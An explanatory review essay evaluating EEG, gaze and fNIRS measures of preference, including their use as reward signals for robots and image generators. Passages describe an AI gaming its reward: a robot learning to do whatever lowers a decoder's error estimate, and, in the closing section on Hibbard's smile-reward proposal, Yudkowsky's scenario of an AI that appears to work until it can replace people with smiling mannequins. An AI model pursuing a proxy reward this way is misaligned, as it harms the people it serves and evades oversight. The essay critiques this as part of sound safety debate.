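This matters most for their attempt to forecast popularity in the wider population. They ranked the six commercials by their YouTube statistics, and separately by the answers of 172 people online, then tried to predict those rankings from the laboratory EEG. Adding EEG improved the predictions by about 13% in both cases. But each commercial had the same correct rank for every viewer. If its cuts, music and brightness produced a recognisable pattern in most viewers' EEG, a model could learn to recognise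 the commercial and repeat the rank it had seen in training. The hit-song prediction had the same problem, with 24 songs instead of six commercials. Hakim and colleagues suggest that others could use their trained model to compare any set of advertisements, but they did not test it on any commercial outside the original six.

The order in which people see things can also produce a misleading result. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem, known as the block-design confound, in EEG research in 2020. Suppose a researcher shows someone ten minutes of products they like and then ten minutes of products they dislike. Meanwhile, the electrode gel dries and the person gets sleepy, and both change the EEG. If the researcher cuts the recording into one-second pieces and divides them randomly into training and test sets, almost every test piece will have come from just before or after a training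 piece. A model can then score very well by distinguishing early pieces from late ones, even if the person's brain responds identically to every product. Mixing the products together guards against this, and Hakim and colleagues showed their commercials in random order.

These problems make high scores from small EEG studies hard to interpret. *Like/Dislike Prediction for Sport Shoes With Electroencephalography* reports 94% accuracy for 15 people looking at 25 shoe designs. Judging how well the model would work for a new customer requires its score on people it was not trained on, since EEG also reflects head shape, electrode fit and many other things unrelated to shoes. The facial-coding study of advertisements ran such a test, and its score for purchase intent fell when the same viewers no longer appeared in both the training and test data. *REFORMS* (2023), the checklist promoted by the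 hit-song critics, advises researchers to keep all of one person's samples in either the training data or the test data.

### A comparison of newer models

*EEG-Based Consumer Behavior Prediction* (Afshar and Azimi, 2025) lists eight earlier studies whose best accuracies ranged from 72% to 97%. Its own results are much less impressive but probably more informative, because it uses a public dataset with more people than most of those studies had and reports how many purchases each model found. In the dataset, 42 Greek speakers browsed a supermarket brochure with 144 products and each marked about 18 that they would buy.

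Afshar and Azimi compared older methods with graph neural networks, which treat the electrodes as points in a network and account for how their signals relate. After they discarded very brief looks at a product, purchases made up roughly 21% of the remaining cases, judging from the reported scores. The first row of the table shows the result of always predicting "no purchase".

| Model | Accuracy | Purchases found | "Buy" predictions that were right |
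|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no purchase" | About 79% | 0% | None made |
| Gaussian process (most accurate) | 79% | 2% | 60% |
| Logistic regression, selected features | 64% | 51% | 29% |
| Graph network with highest accuracy | 69% | 25% | 26% |
| Graph network that found most purchases | 62% | 54% | 29% |

The most accurate model predicted no purchase almost every time. The models that found about half the purchases were wrong 71% of the time when they predicted a purchase, which is a little better than the error rate of about 79% from picking products at random.

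Afshar and Azimi conclude that graph networks were generally better at finding purchases, which is true on average, but the best graph network hardly differed from logistic regression, a decades-old method. They chose and scaled their features using only the training data. However, they don't describe keeping each person's recordings entirely in either the training or the test data, so even these weak results may overstate how well the models would work on new shoppers.

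### The evidence for added value

Hakim and colleagues also compare their work with seven earlier EEG studies of preferences, advertising and audiences. Five of these had no separate test data, so they showed only how well a model could fit the data it was built on. The two that used test data did not compare EEG with self-reports. Neither did Telpaz and colleagues, according to Hakim and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Telpaz study. Venkatraman and colleagues, whose study was one of the five without test data, compared EEG with a full advertising questionnaire and found that EEG did not improve the forecast.

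Some studies report more favourable results. Rotterdam School of Management (2015) presented a study by two of its researchers, Boksem and Smidts, as the first evidence that brain measures could add significantly to forecasts of consumer choice. The study compared EEG with how much people liked films and would pay for them, but it was one of the five without separate test data. In *Frontal Brain Asymmetry and Willingness to Pay*, differences between the left and right sides of the brain accounted for 27.5% of the variation in what 16 people would pay for products. Product type accounted for about 45%, and the two together for 64%. EEG therefore explained more than product type alone, though again only in data used to fit the model.

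In a 2018 review, Hakim and Levy wrote that the field had yet to agree on a method or reach conclusive results. The newer studies introduced in an editorial by Bilucaglia and colleagues (2025) still vary widely in what they record, what they predict and which models they use, so it is hard to combine their results into one estimate of how well EEG works. According to *The Brain as Predictor*, from ERIM, a research institute at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, evidence that brain measures can predict market responses remains limited, and these measures need to beat conventional ones significantly to be worth using.

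Neuromarketing companies promise to improve on what people say in surveys. Hakim and colleagues note that these companies often share neither the data needed to check their predictions nor their methods, which they treat as trade secrets. Many also use simple headsets with a few dry electrodes, which the researchers consider unreliable and advise against. A client could ask a vendor to record its predictions for new advertisements before their release, then compare their accuracy with that of a cheap survey. The published studies give some reason to expect EEG to contain information about preferences, but little reason to expect it to predict much better than the survey.

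### Playlists chosen from a pulse

Zak's plans go beyond helping record companies. He told Scientific American that wearable devices could passively monitor people and recommend music, films or television, and asked, "Who wouldn't want that?" He imagines a service that people would sign up for and that would anonymise their data. Hoda Khalil, a data scientist who has also studied hit songs, replied that many users accept terms and conditions without reading them.

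The hit-song study offers no support for personal recommendations, even apart from the leakage. Its models used averages across listeners, so they did not predict which songs any one person would enjoy. The researchers asked participants whether they would play each song again. The answers had no significant relation to immersion or retreat, which Merritt and colleagues describe as expected because they regard such self-reports as unreliable. But playlists are meant for songs people want to play again, and a service that used immersion to build them would be choosing songs by a score that, in this study, had no significant relation to whether listeners said they would replay them.

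## Eye movements during choices between AI-generated images

Developers of AI image generators can ask people which of two images they prefer. A second AI system, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the kinds of images people pick. Developers then adjust the generator to produce images that score higher.

When people choose between two AI-generated images, the data usually contain only the choice, so a firm preference and a guess look identical. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they chose, to find out what their gaze could reveal beyond the choice.

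### The last second before a choice

Researchers at Columbia University had 30 people make 60 choices each, 1,800 in total. Participants saw a text prompt and two images made from it, took as long as they liked, and pressed an arrow key for the image they preferred. They then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Each choice took 11 seconds on average. Most of the images were good, so the differences were often subtle.

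A few seconds before the key press, people divided their gaze evenly between the two images. About a second before it, their gaze began to move towards the image they would choose, and by the key press they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Psychologists call this shift the gaze cascade.

| What the model predicted | What it used | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Last fixation only | 76% | 50% |
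| Choice | All gaze features | 75.1% | 50% |
| Choice | All except the last fixation | 67.6% | 50% |
| High confidence | Number of switches between images | 66.1% | 55% |
| High confidence | All gaze features | 62.4% | 55% |
| High confidence | Response time | 58.1% | 55% |

A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one spot. The location of the last fixation predicted the choice as well as all the gaze features combined, but the location of the first fixation did not help predict it.

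Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret the 67.6% as evidence that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the decision. They removed the location of the last fixation, but don't describe removing the last second from the other features, such as total viewing time. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, only 0.17 seconds less. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% during the last second, it averages 65%, which gives that image up to 0.3 seconds more than the other. The final shift could therefore account for the whole difference. Recalculating the features without the last second would show whether it does.

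### How sure the person was

Predicting the choice has little practical value when the person is about to press a button anyway. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that training a reward model on gaze alone may be premature, partly for this reason. They see more promise in using gaze to estimate how sure people are. Participants switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times a second when it was high, so the extra switching was not just a result of taking longer to decide. The number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy. A developer could give the more confident choices extra weight in training, discard the doubtful ones or ask someone else to check them.

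However, a computer can record response time without an eye tracker. Response time had an accuracy of only 58%, but its AUC was 0.66, against 0.70 for the number of switches, so the eye tracker's advantage may be quite small. Both measures were also tested against participants' own reports of how sure they were, which took one extra key press. A developer who wants to know how sure people are could ask them, unless there is reason to distrust their answers.

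The researchers did not train a reward model, so it remains unclear whether weighting choices by gaze would improve one. Discarding doubtful choices could even make the model worse, because someone may hesitate when two images are equally good, and that is useful information for a model that has to score them.

### A model of looking and choosing

In 2010, Ian Krajbich and colleagues proposed the attentional drift-diffusion model to explain how looking and choosing are connected. According to *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, their participants rated 70 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. People more often chose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated the two equally.

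The model treats a decision as a running total, x, of the evidence for one option over the other. The total starts at zero. The person chooses the left option if x reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1. At each moment, x changes according to where the person is looking:

Looking left: new x = old x + d(L − θR) + noise

Looking right: new x = old x + d(θL − R) + noise

L and R are the values of the two options to that person, and d sets how fast evidence accumulates. The number θ, between 0 and 1, discounts the value of the option the person is not looking at. Evidence for an option therefore accumulates faster while the person looks at it, unless θ is 1, when gaze has no effect.

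For an example, take the settings that Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, used in a simulation, where θ is 0.5 and d is 0.001 per millisecond. Suppose two images are each worth 0.5 to someone. Each millisecond of looking left adds 0.001 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.00025 to x, and each millisecond of looking right subtracts the same amount. After 750 milliseconds on the left image and 250 on the right, ignoring noise:

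x = (750 × 0.00025) − (250 × 0.00025) = +0.125

The evidence now favours the left image, although the person values both equally. With the simulation's level of noise, x would be above zero about 65% of the time. But if the left image were worth 0.2 and the right one 0.8, the same pattern of looking would put x at −0.325, which still clearly favours the right. In the model, gaze therefore meaningfully affects the choice only when the options are close in value.

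### Whether looking changes the choice

People might choose something because they looked at it, or look at it because they are about to choose it. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* explains that telling these apart requires an experiment that controls where people look.

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), the study that named the gaze cascade, Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues showed people two faces that the same people had rated about equally attractive. The faces took turns on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300. After six rounds, people chose the longer-shown face as more attractive 59% of the time. When both faces appeared in the centre, so that viewers did not have to move their eyes, they chose it 46% of the time. Shimojo and colleagues concluded that people look more at what they like and come to like what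 they look at, in a loop that ends in a choice. The groups were small, with 15 people in the main test and 10 in the control.

Other findings make the cascade look less like a sign of liking. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites studies that found the same bias when people answered questions unrelated to preference, and even when they had to pick the item they did not want. A system that recorded the cascade but not the question could therefore label the most disliked item as the favourite.

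Krajbich has since helped to test his own model in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026), which reanalysed the original snack data and several later datasets. In the equations above, the discount multiplies an option's value, so if both images were worth 1 instead of 0.5, the same look would move x twice as far. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when people like both options a lot, but it did not. The model also predicts that people who choose the snack they rated lower will have looked at it for especially long, since the extra looking would have made them more likely to choose it, but the data showed no such difference.

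The researchers then tried a model in which gaze has no influence on the choice. The person decides first, and their eyes usually reach the chosen item before their finger presses the key. The eyes jump suddenly in each trial, but at different times, so averaging over many trials produces a gradual cascade. This model reproduced both the cascade and the link between the last fixation and the choice. It also correctly predicted that people's gaze would continue to shift towards the chosen item just after the key press.

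Viewing time predicted choices better than the model allowed. The model also didn't explain why, when people looked only two or three times before choosing, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the item they had seen first. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects processes both before and after the decision. If so, some of the 76% accuracy in the Columbia study may come from detecting choices that people had already made but not yet reported.

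### Decisions timed by gaze

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) tried to change people's answers by controlling only when they had to answer. Twenty people heard statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and looked freely at two possible answers on a screen. The computer had secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a person had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and the other answer for at least 250, the computer removed both and asked for a decision.

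People chose the target 58% of the time, and in interviews afterwards none of them reported noticing that their gaze affected the timing. In a second experiment, 21 people who could also answer early chose the target 55% of the time.

If a person's gaze did not meet the rule within three seconds, the computer asked for an answer anyway, and the researchers excluded the trial. *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020) describes an objection to this exclusion that Newell and Le Pelley raised in 2018. Someone who already prefers the other answer may barely glance at the target, so excluding these time-outs removes many trials in which the person would have rejected the target.

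Excluding trials that timed out could alone produce a result as large as the one Pärnamets and colleagues reported. Suppose the timing has no effect, and that in 100 trials people prefer the target in 50 and the other answer in 50. About 16% of the trials in the first experiment timed out. If 16 trials time out here, all of them ones in which people prefer the other answer, people choose the target in 50 of the remaining 84, or about 60%.

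When the time-outs were put back, the original result fell to 54%, which was still statistically significant. Newell and Le Pelley found no effect on moral questions in their own replication once they included all the trials. Falandays and Spivey suspected that many people in that replication already had firm opinions, so they reworded the questions until students were almost evenly split. In their experiment, 56 students chose the target in 52.3% of all trials. A simple test found this significant, but a stricter one that allowed for differences between people and questions did not (p ≈ 0.09). (Spivey had also worked on the original study.)

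*The Power of Attention* avoided the problem of excluded trials by showing people the answers one at a time, in sequences copied from earlier participants' eye movements. Guiding attention accounted for at most about 11% of the link between attention and choice, and changed only about 1% of choices. Attention may well influence choice, but much less than one would infer from the 58% figure.

### When the system also controls the screen

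The timing method could work even if gaze has no effect on preference. If a person wavers between two answers and their gaze reveals which one they currently favour, a computer can ask for their choice when they favour the one its designer wants. A system that reads gaze and controls the screen could therefore influence the preference it is supposed to measure, then record the result as the user's own. It could also influence answers through the mouse. Falandays and colleagues found a small effect on people's answers when they made a computer mouse move slightly more easily in one direction.

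A shift of two percentage points would hardly matter for one choice between images, but it would change about 20,000 of a million close choices. A reward model trained on the full million would partly learn the effects of the screen's design.

Falandays and colleagues also imagine a diner who has given up veal on moral grounds but still finds it tempting. The waiter happens to arrive while she is looking at the veal, and she orders it. If he had arrived a second or two later, she might have chosen the chicken. Her order shows a preference at that moment, but it conflicts with a commitment she endorses. A system that waited for her to look at the veal before asking would exploit that conflict.

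Pärnamets and colleagues suggest using their method in portable eyewear that would monitor shoppers and help time "interventions on consumers". Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that others could use gaze to infer preferences covertly and manipulate people, and call for explicit consent and disclosure. Designers could also make the timing and position of the options independent of gaze, as the Columbia study did by placing the images at random and letting people answer whenever they liked.

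### Gaze features in reward models

Some researchers have already added gaze to reward models, mostly for text. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) introduced GazeReward, which uses artificial gaze data because recordings of real readers are expensive and most preference datasets don't include them. A separate model estimates how people would look at each word or part of a word, such as how long they would spend reading it. A small neural network then converts these estimates into a form that the reward model can combine with the text. The reward model still trains on people's choices between pairs of responses, as it would without gaze (*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, 2026).

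The artificial gaze comes from the text alone, so it is the same for every reader. It may give the reward model useful general information about reading, but it can't show whether a particular reader hesitated or had already decided. If these features made the model more accurate, that would not be evidence that the system had detected what a particular person wanted.

Real gaze recordings could contain that information, and so could the EEG that other researchers use to guide image generators. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite one project that used eye tracking to build preference data for training a language model to write with a particular sentiment, and another that added gaze data when training a model to classify sentences as linguistically acceptable or not. Both tasks are narrower than learning what someone wants from an assistant or an image generator. A more relevant test would train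 one reward model with real gaze and another with response times and stated confidence, then compare how well they predict new people's choices.

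## Robots and image generators corrected by brain signals

A person can judge each of two images as a whole, but nobody could press a key to rate every one of the hundreds of small movements a robot arm makes when reaching for a can. Some researchers therefore record the brain activity of people watching a machine work, and use a decoder to turn the recording into a running score. The machine can then learn from the score, or try again when the score is low.

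### From a noticed mistake to a reward

When someone notices a mistake, their own or a machine's, their EEG shows a brief response called an error-related potential. The response is involuntary, so people can give feedback just by watching. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal for reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to earn more reward.

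The process has four steps:

1. A person watches the machine act.
2. A decoder takes two seconds of the person's EEG and estimates the probability, p, that they saw an error.
3. A formula converts the probability into a reward. Kim and colleagues used 1 − p, so an 80% chance of an error earns 0.2 and a 10% chance earns 0.9.
4. The learning algorithm combines this with any other rewards, such as a bonus for finishing the task, and updates the policy.

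In a follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula so that probable errors cost the machine points and a completely unsure decoder has no effect:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. If α is 0.3, an action with an 80% chance of being an error loses 0.09 points, and one with a 10% chance gains 0.12.

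An error-related potential doesn't necessarily show that the person disliked what happened. Kim and colleagues used EEG from people who had watched a robot do things they didn't expect. Someone who expects a clumsy robot to drop a can might respond only weakly when it does, and might respond more strongly when the robot takes a surprising but better route.

### A simulated arm and recorded brains

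In a computer simulation, the robot arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a target without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The EEG came from a dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng had published in 2019, for which 12 people had watched a real robot, so none of them saw the simulated arm move. In a master's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) also explains that the recordings were replayed. "Real-time" feedback in these papers therefore means that the software processed old recordings as if they were arriving live.

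Neither paper explains how the researchers matched these recordings to the arm's actions. If they played an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, they already had a rule for what counted as wrong, and the EEG only added noise to a reward they could have given directly. If they played the recordings in a fixed order whatever the arm did, the signal contained no information about the arm's movements, and any improvement would need another explanation, such as the extra reward changing how much the arm explored. Training another arm on the same recordings in shuffled order would help show which they did.

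In the first study, a robot arm that received only a reward for finishing the task and penalties for collisions never succeeded late in training. With the brain signal added, it succeeded 39% of the time. With a detailed, hand-designed reward, it succeeded 54% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the last two results comparable. A gap of 15 percentage points is large for that description, though success varied a lot between runs.

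The researchers consider it unsurprising that the brain-trained arm took less direct routes than the one with the hand-designed reward, because the aim was to follow people's implicit preferences, such as keeping a safe distance from objects. But nobody had expressed a preference about this arm's routes. The researchers measured how far it strayed from a path they had chosen in advance.

In the follow-up, the arm's success rate depended on the weight (α) given to the brain signal. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and 14% with a weight of 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that a high weight amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm too cautious. Their table lists an average of 2.54 collisions without the signal, and 2.98, 3.74 and 2.41 with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These figures don't support their conclusion that small to moderate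 weights reduced collisions.

If the researchers did match error recordings to the arm's errors, these studies support the idea that an algorithm can learn from feedback as noisy as decoded EEG. They don't show that a person can teach a robot arm by watching it.

### A slower signal from a headband

fNIRS, which measures blood flow in the front of the brain, tolerates movement better than EEG does. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded it from 25 people in three simulated tasks. In one, a robot moved a cube to a marked spot. The others were the video games Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird. Participants either watched a program perform the task or controlled it themselves.

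In the watching condition, the program played well at first, then began choosing worse actions at a random moment. The robot might carry the cube smoothly to the wrong place, or jerk about and drop it. The decoder used the blood-flow signal to estimate how well the program was playing. Santaniello and colleagues scored the decoder with F1, which combines the share of bad moments it finds with the share of moments it flags as bad that really are bad. The average F1 score was 0.67 for telling good play from bad, where guessing would score 0.50, and 0.46 for telling three grades of play apart, where guessing would score 0.33.

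These scores come from decoders trained on other data from the same people. They may also be too high because of data leakage, since the researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows and don't say whether they kept neighbouring windows together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

On people whose data the decoder had not seen, the scores for good against bad play ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 across the six conditions, with an average of 0.49. That is no better than guessing. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised the average to about 0.55. (The abstract gives this as an increase of 17%, although the scores in the paper's table imply about 13%.)

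Another difficulty is that blood flow takes five to seven seconds to respond. A robot can make many movements in that time, so it would be hard for a learning algorithm to identify which one caused the response. Santaniello and colleagues did not train any robot or game player on the signals. They present the dataset as a first step and cite earlier studies in which error-related potentials made training more efficient.

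### Choosing a sensation in virtual reality

*Neuroadaptive Haptics* (Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues, 2025) used live EEG to adjust what people experienced in virtual reality. Participants wore a headset and a glove that could vibrate, and they picked up virtual objects. Each object changed colour when grasped, either with no other feedback or with a sound, a vibration or both, depending on the setting. A learning program tried to find the setting that felt most like the real world to each person. It learned from their ratings in one session and from a decoder's output, based on their EEG, in another.

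The preprint's abstract described the program's performance as "comparable across feedback sources", but this was mostly because it did badly with both ratings and EEG. Among the eight people who completed this part, the program settled on the right setting for three when it used ratings and for two when it used EEG. Picking at random from the four settings would be right for two people out of eight on average. The journal version, *Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025), drops the claim from its abstract and describes the performance as poor.

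The researchers had also predicted that the program would need the same number of tries with either kind of feedback. The average difference was zero, but it varied so much between people that they could not establish equivalence. Even a clear match would have been weak evidence that the two kinds of feedback were equally good, because their formula seems to make the program choose largely at random at first and almost stop exploring after about 20 tries. The session ended once the program had picked the same setting five times in a row, so many sessions would end after 25 to 30 tries however good the feedback was. The researchers did observe sessions of that length.

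The decoder had looked good beforehand, with 70% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.8 on ratings from the first part of the experiment. But people rated two of the four settings more highly as time went on, so even a program that read their opinions perfectly would have had to adjust as those opinions changed.

### An image generator that tries again

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, wanted to help people whose illness makes it hard for them to speak or type, though their participants were ten healthy people with an average age of 21.5. Each participant wore an EEG cap for 130 trials. In each trial, they read a prompt for five seconds, saw it with an AI-generated image for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then rated the image again. The researchers excluded trials in which the two ratings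 disagreed and used up to 50 satisfied and 50 unsatisfied trials per person from the rest.

The best decoder was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and had an AUC of 0.88. Other researchers had pretrained it on a large collection of EEG recordings. A simpler method scored 77.9%, so the result doesn't depend on one elaborate model.

The 80.7% figure probably describes a decoder that had already trained on the same people. Zhang and colleagues don't state how they divided participants between training and test, but their appendix lists an accuracy for each person, and they acknowledge there that performance without calibration for the individual "is still limited". A new user should therefore expect lower accuracy unless they first rate a batch of images. Excluding inconsistent ratings also made the test easier than real use, where people will sometimes be unsure.

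It's also uncertain how much of the signal came from the brain. The decoder used EEG from before the button press, and was most accurate one to two seconds before it. Electrodes over the brain areas that control movement contributed least. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the decoder wasn't just detecting a finger about to move. But the frontal electrodes contributed most, and these also pick up eye movements and blinks. The researchers discarded the channels that recorded the eyes, but don't describe removing the effects of eye movements from the other channels. People may look back and forth between the prompt and the image more when the image is faulty. Those eye movements would still be a usable signal of dissatisfaction, but an eye tracker could detect them without an EEG cap.

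The decoder then controlled a loop in which a generator made an image and the person looked at it. If the decoder estimated at least a 50% chance that the person was satisfied, the loop ended. Otherwise a vision-language model, an AI system that can process both images and text, compared the image with the original prompt and wrote a new prompt to fix the defects, up to a limit of five rewrites. The EEG indicated only whether the person was satisfied, so the vision-language model had to identify the defects without guidance from the signal.

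### The missing control

Five people judged images from seven generators before and after the loop, and every generator did better afterwards. The table shows how often people were satisfied with the images from four of them. The last column is calculated, not measured. It assumes that rewriting the prompt has no effect, so each new image is as likely to satisfy as the first, and that the decoder is right 80% of the time.

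| Generator | First image | After the loop | Retrying without better prompts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 70% |
| Doubao-seedream-4-0 | 58% | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% |

In the calculation, all of the improvement comes from the decoder, which tends to stop the loop when the person likes an image. This could account for most of the gain with GPT-4o, but only about a quarter of the gain with Stable Diffusion XL. The new prompts therefore probably made the Stable Diffusion XL images themselves better.

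The opposite explanation is that the new prompts account for nearly all of the effect and the decoder for almost none. The vision-language model had access to both the prompt and the image, so if someone asked for seven ice cubes and the image showed five, it could detect the error without EEG.

Telling these explanations apart would require running the same rewriting process without EEG, for example by rewriting every prompt a fixed number of times or using the vision-language model to determine when to stop. Zhang and colleagues compare the final images only with the first ones. Their appendix discusses how different generators perform on hard prompts but doesn't include such a control.

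They argue that because they did not change the vision-language model, the improvements must come solely from the EEG-controlled process. This doesn't follow, since an unchanged model can still write a better prompt. They also take the steady rise in quality with each round as evidence that the EEG was guiding the process, but the same rise would occur if each rewrite fixed a few more defects.

### False alarms when most images are good

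The decoder trained on equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images, but unsatisfying ones should become rarer as generators improve. Suppose that 90% of images already satisfy the user and that the decoder is right 80% of the time on both kinds. Out of 1,000 images:

- 100 are unsatisfying, and the decoder raises an alarm for 80 of them.
- 900 are satisfying, and it wrongly raises an alarm for 180 of them.

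Only 80 of the 260 alarms, or about 31%, are correct. More than two-thirds of the prompts the system rewrote would be for images the user already liked. If good and bad images were equally common, 80% of the alarms would be correct.

These mistakes matter because the loop keeps only the newest image, so a false alarm can replace an image the person likes with one they don't. Designers could reduce the harm by saving earlier images, or by requiring stronger evidence of dissatisfaction when bad images are rare, though the second option would miss more of the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same 50% threshold for everyone. Robots have the same problem, because when a competent robot makes few errors, most of the alarms about it may be false.

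### What the decoders learned to match

Santaniello and colleagues suggest that explicit feedback may miss nuances in how people assess a machine, but the decoders in these studies learned from ordinary labels.

| Signal and task | What counted as the right answer |
|---|---|
| EEG, robot arm | Whether the robot in the original experiment had made an error |
| fNIRS, robot and games | How well the program was playing |
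| EEG, virtual reality | The person's rating, above or below their own median |
| EEG, generated images | The person's button press, if they gave the same answer twice |

The decoder's scores therefore can't show that brain signals are a better guide than the person's own report. Suppose someone presses "satisfied" out of politeness, and the decoder correctly detects that they dislike the image. The researchers would count this as a decoder error. If the person is polite often enough, the decoder will learn to label their polite approval as satisfaction. A decoder with a perfect score would always agree with the button, so its only advantage would be convenience.

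A decoder could do better than its training labels if some of those labels are wrong because people pressed the wrong button by accident. Such accidents have no consistent link to EEG, so a decoder trained on many examples may learn to ignore them and be right in some cases where the button press was wrong. This wouldn't work for errors caused by politeness, shame or wishful thinking, which push answers in a consistent direction. Even for accidents, scoring the decoder against the same faulty button presses would not reveal the improvement.

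To show that the brain signal is better than the button press, researchers need a third measure that the decoder was not trained on. They could ask people a week later which image they had actually used, or let them discuss their choice and then decide again. If the decoder predicted these outcomes better than the original button press did, that would be evidence in its favour. None of these studies has such a measure, whereas the crowdfunding forecasts from brain scans could be checked against Kickstarter results.

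The robot and fNIRS studies are even further from measuring what people want, because their labels came from the machine's performance. A decoder trained on such labels may learn to recognise when a robot has failed, but it has no examples of a person disliking a robot's success. If someone trying to eat less sugar watched a robot deliver a chocolate bar perfectly and wished it had brought an apple, these datasets would still count the delivery as good performance.

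### When asking is costly or impossible

Defenders of these systems can argue that a decoder could be useful even if it is no better than self-report. It could learn from a person's clear answers in a calibration session, then infer what they want when asking would be slow, distracting or impossible. This is more plausible than claiming that a decoder outperforms self-report, but the benefits still have to justify the time and effort of calibration.

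In the virtual-reality study, each person gave 140 ratings to train the decoder, 35 for each of the four settings. The researchers also used the averages of these ratings to determine which setting was right for that person, so they already knew the setting the decoder was meant to identify before it was ready. Calibration could still be worthwhile if a decoder kept working for weeks and could adjust many other settings, but Gehrke and colleagues worry that theirs may have become less accurate within minutes as people's mental state changed.

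The image study has a similar problem, since a button works better than its decoder for anyone who can press one. A session lasted about an hour and a half and produced a decoder that was wrong about a fifth of the time. The researchers judged the decoder against button presses, which take only a moment.

The case for using error-related potentials is stronger with fast-moving robots, because a person can't press a button for every movement and the brain response needs no effort. Kim and colleagues trained each person's decoder on recordings from the other 11 people and report accuracies of mostly 70% to 90%, although they don't state how common errors were. If the decoders work as well with live EEG, a new user might need little or no calibration. A robot could sensibly respond to an alarm by pausing and asking whether something was wrong. Even if only 31% of the alarms were correct, a false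 one would then interrupt the person briefly and would not teach the robot anything wrong. Using the signal directly as a reward is riskier, because the robot would learn to do whatever lowers the decoder's estimate of error, whether or not the person likes it.

A decoder like Zhang's is harder to calibrate for people who can't report at all, because they can't supply the ratings it needs. The fNIRS results suggest that training it on other people may not be enough. Researchers could instead show the person images that clearly match or don't match a prompt, and use the known answers as labels. But the decoder might then detect only obvious mismatches, such as the wrong number of ice cubes, and miss the person's dislike of an image that follows the prompt exactly.

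Researchers could test this first on people who can speak, by training a decoder only on obvious successes and failures and then checking whether it predicts the same people's ratings on matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues used prompts involving both counting and aesthetics, so their dataset may already contain suitable examples, but they don't report accuracy separately for the two.

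## The proposal to reward an AI for human smiles

A robot rewarded according to the output of a brain-signal decoder will learn to do whatever raises that output. People were debating the possible consequences before anyone had built such a robot. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed that machines far more intelligent than humans should be rewarded whenever people look and sound happy.

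### Love instead of laws

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected intelligent machines within about a century and doubted that rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm humans, could keep them safe. Applying any law takes judgement, and Hibbard worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to give machines emotions, by which he meant values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, as hunger and pain do in animals.

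Under his plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what they had learned permanently into a more intelligent machine as the source of its rewards. That machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, so that it wouldn't act only to produce the next smile. Its rewards could also include measures such as health and wealth.

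Hibbard foresaw some problems with this proposal, including that a machine maximising average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people, since each death would raise the average. He therefore took a mother's love as his model, because a mother values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. He also thought it very dangerous to give a machine any values in its own interest. He expected the public to support regulations requiring all this, much as it supports car safety rules.

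### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected to the proposal on a public mailing list in May 2003. Hibbard's reply quotes him as writing that a euphoria drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would meet such a machine's goal. The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins. In a 2006 draft book chapter, he replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy.

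In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, which even the neural networks of the time could learn to do.

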